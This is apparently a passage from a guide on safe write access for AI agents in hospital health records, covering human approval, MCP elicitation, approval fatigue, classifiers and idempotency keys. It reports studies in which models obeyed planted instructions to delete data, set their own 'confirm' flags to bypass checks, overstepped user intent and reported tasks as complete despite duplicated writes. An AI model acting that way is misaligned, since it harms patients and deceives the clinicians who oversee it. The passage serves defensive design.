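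*Sapien* keeps the history in the engine. It turns a policy into an automaton, a set of states with fixed moves between them, and advances the automaton each time an allowed call finishes. A rule such as "read the allergies, then order" becomes two steps, and the engine rejects any order placed before the allergies have been read.

Even a complete session history leaves out what other people have done. Checking a patient's total daily dose against a limit requires the orders that nurses and other doctors entered by hand, and only the EHR has all of them. The EHR also has to check the limit and save the order as a single operation. Otherwise, two orders that arrive at the same moment could each pass the check and together exceed the limit.

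## Human approval

Code can reject an order for 5,000 mg of amoxicillin, but it can't judge whether a patient with a sore throat needs an antibiotic. When a write depends on that kind of judgement, or would be hard to reverse, the usual safeguard is to require a person's approval first.

Human approval is a decision that a person makes outside the model and that a tool call requires before it can run. If the model could supply the decision itself, a sentence planted in a referral letter it reads could lead it to approve the call. The person's answer also has to determine whether the call runs, since otherwise the person is only monitoring it.

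Several common features look like approval but don't meet this definition. A `destructiveHint` label stops nothing unless the host prompts because of it, and the label made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts examined in *When Neither Side Confirms*. A log helps staff find a wrong order only after it has reached the chart. A "yes" typed into the chat is weak approval if the model interprets it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the agent then writes the question and can also write to the channel that carries the answer.

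A `confirm` argument is easy to mistake for human approval, but the model fills it in. If `create_medication_order` refused every order without `confirm=true`, the model could add that argument without asking anybody. In tests for *When Neither Side Confirms*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supplied the confirmation without asking on its first attempt in 135 of 160 runs in which a user had asked it to delete a note. A tool that returns a preview and a code, then runs when the model sends the code back, has the same weakness.

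### Two places to ask

The host can request a person's approval before it forwards a tool call, or the server can request it after receiving the call. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also advises hosts to show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so the doctor would see the dose as well as the tool's name.

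A server asks through "elicitation", which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines as a way to request information from the user through the client. For a drug order, it would work like this:

1. The client sends the `create_medication_order` call to the EHR's server.
2. The server holds the order back and replies with a question.
3. The host shows the doctor the question and the name of the server that is asking. The doctor can accept, decline, or cancel by closing the form.
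4. The client sends the call again with the doctor's answer attached, and the server places the order if the doctor approved it.

The server's question might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Order amoxicillin, 500 mg, 3 times a day, for patient 1042?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
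      "required": ["approve"]
    }
  }
}
```

In form mode, the answer passes through the host, so the server has to rely on the host to get it from a person. In URL mode, the doctor opens a web page outside the client, and the server must verify who opened it. An "accept" in this mode means only that the doctor agreed to open the page, so the server must check separately whether the doctor approved the order there.

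Elicitation also depends on the host, which declares its support with each request. A server must not send a question that the host hasn't said it can show. MCP does not specify whether the server should run the tool or refuse without that support, and developers disagree. *When Neither Side Confirms* describes a server for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, whose confirmation rules let the action proceed by default. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect the host to ask. For an ordering tool, the hospital should have the server refuse.

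### Who asks by default

*When Neither Side Confirms*, published in November 2026, measured both sides by reading source code. It counts a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. On the server side, it sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and estimated how destructive tools behave by default:

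| Default behaviour | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| No confirmation and no destructive label | 70% |
| A destructive label only | 20% |
| A check that the model can satisfy itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% interval: 82–95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain. The software that searched for destructive tools missed 83% of them in 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full, so the estimate relies heavily on those 40. But dropping any one repository leaves the total between 87% and 91%. Language models labelled the tools, and two human annotators agreed with the models' choice of row for 58 of 60 tools.

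Even servers that request human approval often run the tool without a response. In the sample, 168 tools use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 30 of them proceed anyway, 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set, and only 38 refuse.

On the host side, the study traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 25 open-source applications and 16 SDKs with their default settings. Seven applications, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompt the user before running the call. Codex CLI decides based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code uses a language model as a classifier. The other 16 applications and all 16 SDKs have no approval step by default, although 12 of the SDKs let developers add one.

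The researchers then paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. This is mostly because 16 of the 25 applications (64%) don't require approval, and servers that ask for it or refuse to run the tool lower the figure only slightly. The share also depends on which hosts the study includes. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%, while adding the SDKs to the original 25 raises it to 74.9%.

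These shares count pairs rather than calls, so an obscure application counts as much as a popular one. They also describe default settings, which an administrator can tighten and a user can loosen by choosing "always allow". AI agents traced the open-source hosts' code, and a second agent repeated 20 of the 41 traces with the same results. The researchers classified the closed-source products from documentation alone.

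### How developers build approval steps

Developers can write their own approval step. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub. Only 37.2% had code that blocks a tool call until the user allows it, while 77.2% had a list of enabled servers or tools and 90.8% had a log. The most common combination, at 40.0%, was a log and a list with no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither a list nor an approval step, so the model could run any connected tool.

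The difference in code is small. In NextChat, one of the paper's examples, the function that handles a tool call logs the request and runs it. Another application, ChatMCP, first shows a dialog that the user has to answer. In simplified form, its code does this:

```
approved = await ask_user(call)
if approved:
    run(call)
```

The `await` makes the program stop until the answer arrives. If the code showed a notice and carried on, the user would have no chance to prevent the call.

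Majeed and colleagues also cite 5ire as an application with an approval step, where the user can allow a tool once, always or never. *When Neither Side Confirms* found no approval step in 5ire's default path. The two studies may have read different versions, but they also differed in method, as Majeed's team checked whether the code contains an approval step and the November study checked whether a new installation uses it. A hospital can check whether its own assistant requires approval by placing a test order for a dummy patient.

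### A test with planted instructions

To see what can happen when nobody asks, the researchers behind *When Neither Side Confirms* built a small server that stores notes. A user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The list came back with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. They ran five low-cost models through four SDKs with default settings, 240 times per model:

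| Model | Runs in which it deleted the tax records |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

Four of the five models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 runs, and the fifth never attempted it. The test included no frontier models, which may resist planted text better. Under identical conditions, the number of deletions per model ranged from 0 to 215, so without an approval step, whether an application carries out such a deletion depends heavily on the model it uses.

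The experiment also tested the `confirm` argument. When the server had only a destructive label, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded. When the server also required `confirm=true` and the planted text didn't mention it, the flag blocked about a quarter of attempts; the other 127 of 169 succeeded because the model set the flag itself. When the planted text named the flag, as an attacker who knew about it could do, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded.

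By contrast, when the researchers ran Crush and Codex CLI, two hosts that prompt for approval, each showed a dialog before the server received any call. Cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion.

### What different defaults would change

*When Neither Side Confirms* calculates what would happen if hosts or servers behaved differently. These are the results for the 25 applications:

| Default | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless flagged tools that prompt the user |
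|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

All figures are shares of application–tool pairs. The last column covers tools that the search software flagged as possibly destructive but reviewers judged harmless.

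Relaying servers' questions changes little because few servers send any. Prompting helps much more because it also covers the many tools that have no labels. The remaining 5.4% are tools that a supplier has labelled read-only or non-destructive even though they can do damage. The true figure is probably higher, because counting the tools that the search software missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

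The approach in the last row eliminates unapproved calls, but the server would have to refuse calls from most hosts, because they can't relay its question to the user. It would refuse even when the host had already obtained the user's approval, because it can't detect that approval. The study suggests letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has asked the user. A hospital that controls both the host and the EHR's server can decide which of them will ask.

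The share of harmless flagged tools that interrupt the user also rises two and a half times when the system prompts for everything not marked as safe. The benefit depends on whether people still read the prompts, which the study did not measure.

### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve.

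Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this pattern approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a question they have answered many times.

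The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than a developer or doctor to worry about damage. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that approval prompts work badly. Still, even if people doing their own work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

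Developers' own accounts are consistent with the experiment. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61%. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. The survey wasn't representative and can't explain this difference, but it gives a hospital little reason to expect that high stakes alone will keep people attentive.

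Approval prompts can fail when they appear too often or don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script may contain any code. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without scrutiny. Prompts that show a command's effects may work better, although the survey shows only a correlation.

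Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about taste and not safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed another 115. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access and much less comfortable with destructive actions or access to sensitive data.

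Salerno and colleagues warn against having the host learn from past answers and stop asking about whatever the user always approves, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A host that learned from a doctor's last fifty approvals at the end of a night shift might stop asking about the orders the doctor had stopped reading.

Asking people to write rules in advance does not necessarily help either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. But a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

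### Classifiers that replace prompts

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a language model decides whether to block an action. According to Anthropic, simple rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project. All other actions go through a fast check, and any flagged as suspicious then go through a slower check that uses reasoning. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

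The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a call and keeps out instructions planted in documents, but it also withholds information the classifier may need. At the hospital, such a classifier could detect that an order for 5,000 mg does not match the doctor's request for 500 mg, but it would miss a penicillin allergy because the allergy list arrives as a tool result.

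The strongest case for replacing approval prompts with a classifier comes from Anthropic's experiment. Its classifier, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap. In a third test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against auto mode, but this adds little because only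 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

The case against the classifier rests on harder examples. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The same version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

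Anthropic compares the classifier with how people typically respond to approval prompts, and does not claim that it beats careful review. The company says switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A classifier is an automated check, so it doesn't count as human approval under the definition above. It can be wrong, like the checker model in the radiology study. Its best use in a hospital may be to screen out routine questions so that doctors see fewer prompts and can give each more attention. The hospital would need to test this on its own orders, because Anthropic's figures come from coding.

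### What an approval covers

Careful review doesn't help if the call that runs differs from the one the person approved. European payment rules address this problem by tying the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee, which the customer must see. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Kodathala and colleagues argue that approvals for agents should likewise cover exactly the action that runs.

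For the hospital's ordering tool, this would take four steps:

1. The host fixes the complete call, including the patient's identifier, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes.
2. It shows the doctor the values in the call itself, and keeps any explanation from the model separate.
3. It records the doctor's decision with the digest, the doctor's identity and an expiry time.
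4. Just before the order runs, the enforcement point computes the digest again.

If *c* is the call that the doctor approved, *c′* the call about to run and *H* the function that computes the digest, the order may run only if

*H*(*c′*) = *H*(*c*),

the approval has not expired, and nobody has used it before. An approval for 500 mg then can't release an order for 5,000 mg. The host should also put the fields in a standard order before computing the digest, so that a harmless change in layout doesn't force the doctor to decide again.

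Current products often fall short of this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems that run agents, and in four of the eight where they could assess this property, the call could change between approval and execution. They also tested 15 language models as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description of an action, and 98% when they read a summary that trusted code had generated from the call. The summary also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how much a doctor would catch, but even an attentive reader can't spot a wrong dose if the description leaves it out.

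Elicitation needs particular care because the client sends the call twice, and the doctor answers in between. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* lets the server attach a block of data to its question, which the client must return unchanged with the second call. The server should include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's main arguments in this block, protect the block against tampering, and reject a second call that doesn't match. These checks don't prevent the same approval from being used twice, so the server has to enforce single use itself.

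"Approved" can also mean different things in different products. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, compares several and finds that DeepSeek Harness grants permission for one call, while an approval in OpenAI's Codex may cover a whole category of commands for a session. If a hospital switched from DeepSeek Harness to Codex and carried over its approval records, a doctor's approval of one order could become permission for many. Majid proposes that the organisation's own system keep the approvals and define what each covers. In the paper's purchasing example, if the agent changes the delivery address on an order the manager has approved, the manager has to decide again. Nobody has yet built or tested this design.

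A digest protects only the data that goes into it. If a user approves `python3 setup.py` and someone rewrites the script before it runs, a digest of the command still matches. The digest has to include the script's contents, or the system has to check them again. Circumstances can also change after approval. If a nurse records a penicillin allergy ten minutes after a doctor approves amoxicillin, the order still matches its digest, so the EHR should run its coded checks again immediately before saving the order.

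Requiring a decision for every exact action produces more prompts, and so more fatigue. A bounded grant is a compromise that lets a person approve a set of actions at once. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the grant fixes every argument except those it explicitly allows to vary within a limit, and it sets a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. For example, a purchasing manager might approve up to five orders of gloves from one supplier today, each for at most €200. A sixth order, or one for €250, would need a new decision.

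Exact approvals can still lead to an outcome the user has forbidden because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, an action that is acceptable by itself can complete a forbidden process. Suppose a doctor tells the assistant never to send patient details outside the hospital, then approves copying a patient summary into a shared folder and later approves emailing that folder to an equipment supplier. Each prompt describes its action accurately, but the doctor will notice the breach at the second prompt only if they remember what is in the folder. The paper proposes tracking where data came from and showing the consequence of the pending action next to the user's original instruction. Its monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects when it could also block actions.

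## Retries, lost replies and undoing a write

A doctor approves amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day, and the host sends the order to the EHR. After thirty seconds without a reply, the host reports a timeout. The order may never have reached the EHR, the EHR may have saved it before the network lost the reply, or the order may still be on its way and be saved a minute later. The host can't tell which of these happened. If the assistant sends the order again, the patient may get a double dose, and if it gives up, the patient may get none.

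### Checking before a retry

An agent can guard against duplicate writes by checking the chart before it retries. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this approach with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email, and used a hidden ledger to record every effect. The six frontier models were told to do everything exactly once. When the service had completed the write but its reply was lost, they duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in flight, they did so in 56% of runs, typically by checking for the write, finding nothing and sending it again.

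Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an assistant acts only on what it observes, and always gets the order placed within a time *T* if the first attempt never arrives. It must then resend the order within *T* of the timeout. Now suppose the first attempt does arrive, but after a delay δ, and that new orders take a time λ to show up in searches. If

δ > *T* + λ,

the assistant has the same information in both cases until it resends. It therefore resends in both, and in the second case the chart ends up with two orders.

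Waiting before the check works if someone knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a host that waited two minutes completed every write exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a host that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

After a fault, agents duplicated 28% of the writes they could check immediately but only 13% of those they had no way to look up, because they usually asked a human operator about the latter. The simulated operator could always find out what had happened, but a hospital's help desk may not be able to.

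Some client libraries automatically repeat a request that times out. When Li added such retries, the share of runs with no missing or repeated write fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate existed before the model received any sign of a problem. A hospital should switch these retries off for any write tool that can't detect a repeated request. Staff also have to check the EHR's own log for duplicates rather than rely on the assistant to report them, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

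### Operation keys

An operation key, which many developers call an idempotency key, makes a retry safe whatever happened to the first attempt. It is an identifier for one intended write, and it works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the host creates a key and stores it with the order.
2. The host sends the order and the key to the EHR.
3. If the key is new to the EHR, it saves the order and the key in a single operation.
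4. If no reply comes, the host sends the same order with the same key.
5. If the EHR already has the key, it creates nothing and returns the original result.

If the first copy never arrived, the retry places the order. If it did arrive, the retry recovers the lost reply. If it arrives after the retry, the EHR ignores it. A key also prevents a duplicate when the network delivers one request twice without reporting an error. The frontier models in Li's study duplicated 74% of such writes because nothing prompted them to check.

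When Li added key support to every service and changed nothing else, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault. In 432 cases an agent resent a delayed request with its original key, and none led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from agents that changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

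The host should therefore create and store the key itself. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) presented three OpenAI models with a timed-out call, its valid key and a second key that gave no protection. When the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40. The other two models always used the valid key. All three ran with reasoning switched off, so the test may exaggerate the problem, but a host that stores the key avoids it.

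Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified in two situations. Either the server guarantees that repeating the request with the same key has no further effect, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. An empty search result is not proof. The guarantee may expire. In their example, the server keeps keys for 24 hours, so a host that returns to an unfinished order after a weekend can't rely on the key.

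A key should identify an intended action, not the content of a request. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) computed keys from the task and the call's arguments, so two identical calls within a task counted as one. If a doctor ordered one dose of a painkiller and later ordered the same dose again, a scheme like this could drop the second order. The hospital can prevent this by creating a separate key for each approval, if each approval covers one order.

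Keys do nothing if the server ignores them. In UndoBench, only three of the 12 test tasks used a service that recognised keys. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, attached keys to every write but recovered from a lost reply in 33% of the runs they could complete without a fault. After Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12 tasks, the rate rose to 97%.

FHIR has a feature that can do this job. In a conditional create, as Oracle's *fhir crud operation create* explains, the client adds a search to its request, and the server creates the record only if nothing matches:

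```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest
If-None-Exist: identifier=urn:hospital:assistant-orders|7731
```

The order itself has to contain the identifier 7731, or a later search won't find it. In *Location header on conditional create*, HL7 accepted a change that has the server answer a repeated request as if it had just created the record, which gives the host the reply it missed. But HL7 also agreed to warn developers that it doesn't expect every server to support conditional operations, so a hospital has to test its own EHR, including what happens when two copies of a request arrive at the same moment.

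A system can prevent duplicate writes and still be unable to tell whether a write went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's host program just after the target system had carried out a write. The target recognised idempotency keys, and the host kept a record of each write it had started. When the host didn't query the target after the crash, there were no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 trials. It determined the outcome in all 100 when it did query the target.

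The full set of safeguards in Xu's test ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. This hardly matters for a hospital assistant that places 1,000 orders a day, since even the slower of the two test machines handled three writes a second. A more serious drawback is that the host didn't mark a write as finished until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu made the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 writes stayed unresolved. Because this step came after the write, failing closed there could not stop the write and only left it for someone to sort out.

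### Eight ways a write can go wrong

A duplicate is one of eight failures in a catalogue that Trofimov and Novikov published in September 2026. They sort the failures by cause: an uncertain outcome, the structure of the agent's workflow, or interaction with others.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What the tool must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain outcome | **Duplicate:** one intended write takes effect twice | An operation key |
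| Uncertain outcome | **Missing effect:** the agent finishes the job, but a write it needed never took effect | A status query |
| Uncertain outcome | **Orphaned compensation:** the agent reverses a write that may never have happened | A status query, or a compensation that checks first |
| Workflow | **Residue:** the agent abandons the job, but one of its writes survives | A declared compensation, or a hold |
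| Workflow | **Premature effect:** a write takes effect before the job is settled | A preview or a hold |
| Workflow | **Contamination:** a completed step depends on one that the agent later withdraws | Stable identifiers, so that software can track dependencies |
| Interaction | **Conflict:** two agents change the same record, and the order matters | A way to put the changes in order |
| Interaction | **Phantom:** the agent cancels a write, but somebody's reaction to it remains | Control over who can see the write before it is final |

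An agent that gets no reply to a write can repeat the write, carry on as if it had worked, or reverse it. Each of these is risky, so the uncertain-outcome group has three members.

Repeating the write can produce the doubled amoxicillin order. Asking the model to write the order again makes the problem worse, because it may generate slightly different arguments. The chart could then contain one order for 500 mg and another for 875 mg, and a search for exact copies would miss the second. The host should instead resend the stored order with its key.

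If the assistant carries on instead, it may tell the doctor that the patient has started amoxicillin when the EHR has no such order. This is a missing effect. If the agent had forgotten to place the order, Trofimov and Novikov would class that as a planning error instead. The tool can prevent a missing effect with a status query, a request to the EHR for the current state of order 7731. A useful answer distinguishes an order that is still in progress from one that failed and can't take effect later. An ordinary chart search returns nothing in either case.

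An agent may also try to play safe by reversing the write. If it pays an invoice, gets no reply and requests a refund, but the payment never went through, the supplier refunds money it never received. At the hospital, an assistant that searches for amoxicillin and cancels whatever it finds could cancel another doctor's order. Trofimov and Novikov class a blind reversal as a failure even when the original write did happen, because the agent was only guessing that it had. The remedy is a compensation that takes the original order's identifier and acts only if that order exists. The tool's supplier should declare what the compensation needs and what counts as success, since some writes cannot truly be reversed.

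The consequences of a write can remain even after it is correctly cancelled. In the catalogue's example, an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but it doesn't reverse what the supplier did. No compensation tool can, because the agent didn't directly cause the supplier's action, so the only protection is to control when outsiders can see the write. A preview shows the effect of a write without making it. A hold makes a provisional version that expires unless someone confirms it, much like an order that stays hidden from the pharmacy until a doctor signs it. Some jobs allow neither, such as negotiating a price, where the agent can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer.

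Previews help with workflow failures too. In another example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the €1,600 total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. Price quotes for both would have shown that the total was too high before the agent booked either.

Jobs that need several writes can also stop halfway. An assistant switching a patient to a new antibiotic might stop the old drug and then fail to order the new one. Keys don't repair a half-finished job. When Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step tasks partway, agents with keys recovered in none of the 315 runs they could otherwise complete. Agents that checked the system's state before retrying recovered in 26%, and every success came from one task, a cloud deployment. In a task that used the version-control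 program Git, a leftover lock file blocked every further step. An agent therefore needs a tool that can repair a half-finished job as well as one that can inspect it. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no host can make irreversible writes to different systems all-or-nothing unless those systems cooperate.

MCP's annotations can't fully express any of the eight capabilities in the table. The closest, `idempotentHint`, supplies no key, and none of the four hints covers status queries, holds or compensation. The November 2025 revision of MCP added experimental "tasks", which give the client a handle for checking on a long-running call. But the network can lose the reply that contains the handle, and then the client can't use it to check on the call. A supplier can still build keys or status queries into a particular tool, but the host's developers have to learn how each tool implements them.

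Trofimov and Novikov have not proved that the catalogue is complete, and they leave formal proofs of its limits to later work. The catalogue also leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong drug.

### MedToolFault and MedGuard

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested unreliable tools on health-record agents in November 2026. MedToolFault takes tasks from MedAgentBench, the simulated record system that Hong and colleagues also used, and makes the tools misbehave in six ways:

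- rejecting a parameter because the interface has changed
- failing temporarily
- returning old or incomplete results
- returning another patient's results
- returning results from conflicting sources
- timing out on a write that may or may not have gone through

The test set has 255 tasks, 60 of which require a write. Adding each eligible fault gave 806 faulty runs for each of nine set-ups, which used eight open models. A run succeeds only if the answer is right, the chart contains the required changes, and nothing forbidden has changed.

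MedGuard is a program that sits between the agent and the tools. On reads, it checks that results belong to the right patient and come from an authoritative source. On writes, it compares the chart before and after:

1. Before the write, it searches for equivalent records.
2. If the reply is ambiguous, it searches again.
3. If there is exactly one new equivalent record, it treats the write as done.
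4. If there is none, it sends the write once more.
5. If there are several, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome open.

On tasks that a model could solve when no fault occurred, unguarded agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault. MedGuard raised the success rate on those tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Good instructions did not explain the gain, because in a separate test MedGuard beat agents that had the same tools and an explicit checklist by 14 to 19 points on three of four models, with no clear difference on the fourth.

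In 60 of the faulty runs, the record system saved the write but reported that the outcome was unknown. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, automatic retries produced 51 duplicates and the unguarded agent produced five. MedGuard produced none with that model or any other. A run without a duplicate isn't always a success, however. The unguarded Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini also made no duplicates here but did poorly overall.

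MedGuard relies on new records appearing at once. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid a saved write from the guard's search, all four models they tested succeeded in 0 of 60 runs. The guard resends a write if its search finds nothing, which repeats the mistake Li's models made with requests in flight. It also depends on nobody else writing to the chart. When another program added an equivalent record, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with the guard, but only three without it. Several clinicians may write in a hospital chart on the same morning, so an operation key would be a safer way to match an order to its request.

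MedGuard also made the record less safe with some models. Among the 202 faulty runs of tasks that required a write, the number with a forbidden change rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini, but fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B. The increases may have occurred because the guard helps a weak model get as far as writing but doesn't check whether it is writing the right thing.

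A lower count of forbidden changes can also be misleading, because the agent may be completing fewer tasks. On a further set of tasks, the guard eliminated forbidden changes by Qwen3.5-9B, which had occurred in 12 of 435 runs, but successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732. The guard had replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, so the model kept repeating the same invalid request and never made the write. A guard should therefore include the specific reason when it blocks a call.

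All of these models are small, with at most 20 billion parameters. Frontier models already check before they retry, so they would probably gain less. The researchers also chose the faults themselves, so the failure rates don't predict how often an agent would fail with a real EHR.

### Restoring a record and undoing its consequences

Suppose the assistant has ordered 5,000 mg of amoxicillin instead of 500 mg, and a pharmacist notices an hour later. The doctor can correct the chart in seconds, but that doesn't undo the first dose if a nurse has already given it.

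FHIR's statuses for medication orders reflect this difference:

| Status | Meaning | Has the patient taken any? |
|---|---|---|
| `on-hold` | Someone has paused the order and may resume it | Possibly |
| `cancelled` | Someone withdrew the order before any dose | No |
| `stopped` | Someone ended a valid order before the last dose | Possibly |
| `entered-in-error` | The order was a mistake | Possibly |

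The status `entered-in-error` is easy to misread. Svaby (2020), in *FHIR Medication Status*, suggested that HL7 had swapped the definitions of `cancelled` and `entered-in-error`, because most users would take "entered in error" to mean that the drug was never started. But HL7 had chosen its wording deliberately. In HL7's *Clarify MedicationStatement.status values*, the responsible group voted 11 to 0 for a definition warning that the patient may have taken some of the drug and that decision-support software should allow for this. According to HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes*, `stopped` is not for orders entered in error.

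An undo tool has to check what happened after the write. If it marked every withdrawn order `cancelled`, some charts would falsely show that the patient had taken nothing. Deleting the order would restore the data exactly, which meets a purely technical definition of "reversible", but it would be worse because it would also remove a warning that the next doctor might need.

Sah and colleagues put a "compensatable" class between reversible and irreversible effects. A dispensed order is compensatable until the patient takes a dose, because staff can still stop it and recover the tablets, though this takes time. A single label on `create_medication_order` therefore can't be right at every stage. Railway's window for restoring deleted storage has a similar limit, since restoring the storage would not bring back business lost during an outage.

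When staff register a tool as reversible, they should record the event that ends the reversible period, who can carry out the reversal, and whom that person must notify. For a drug order, the people to notify are the pharmacist and the patient's nurse as well as the doctor. The undo tool should also check the order's current stage itself. An undo is another write, so its reply can go missing too, and it needs its own operation key. UndoBench lists faults during a reversal as a separate category but has not yet tested any.

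The hospital can allow more time to undo signed orders by holding each one for a few minutes before it reaches the pharmacy. This gives someone a chance to notice a wrong dose of a routine antibiotic. But a patient with sepsis needs antibiotics urgently, so the delay could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

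## Write access in hospitals

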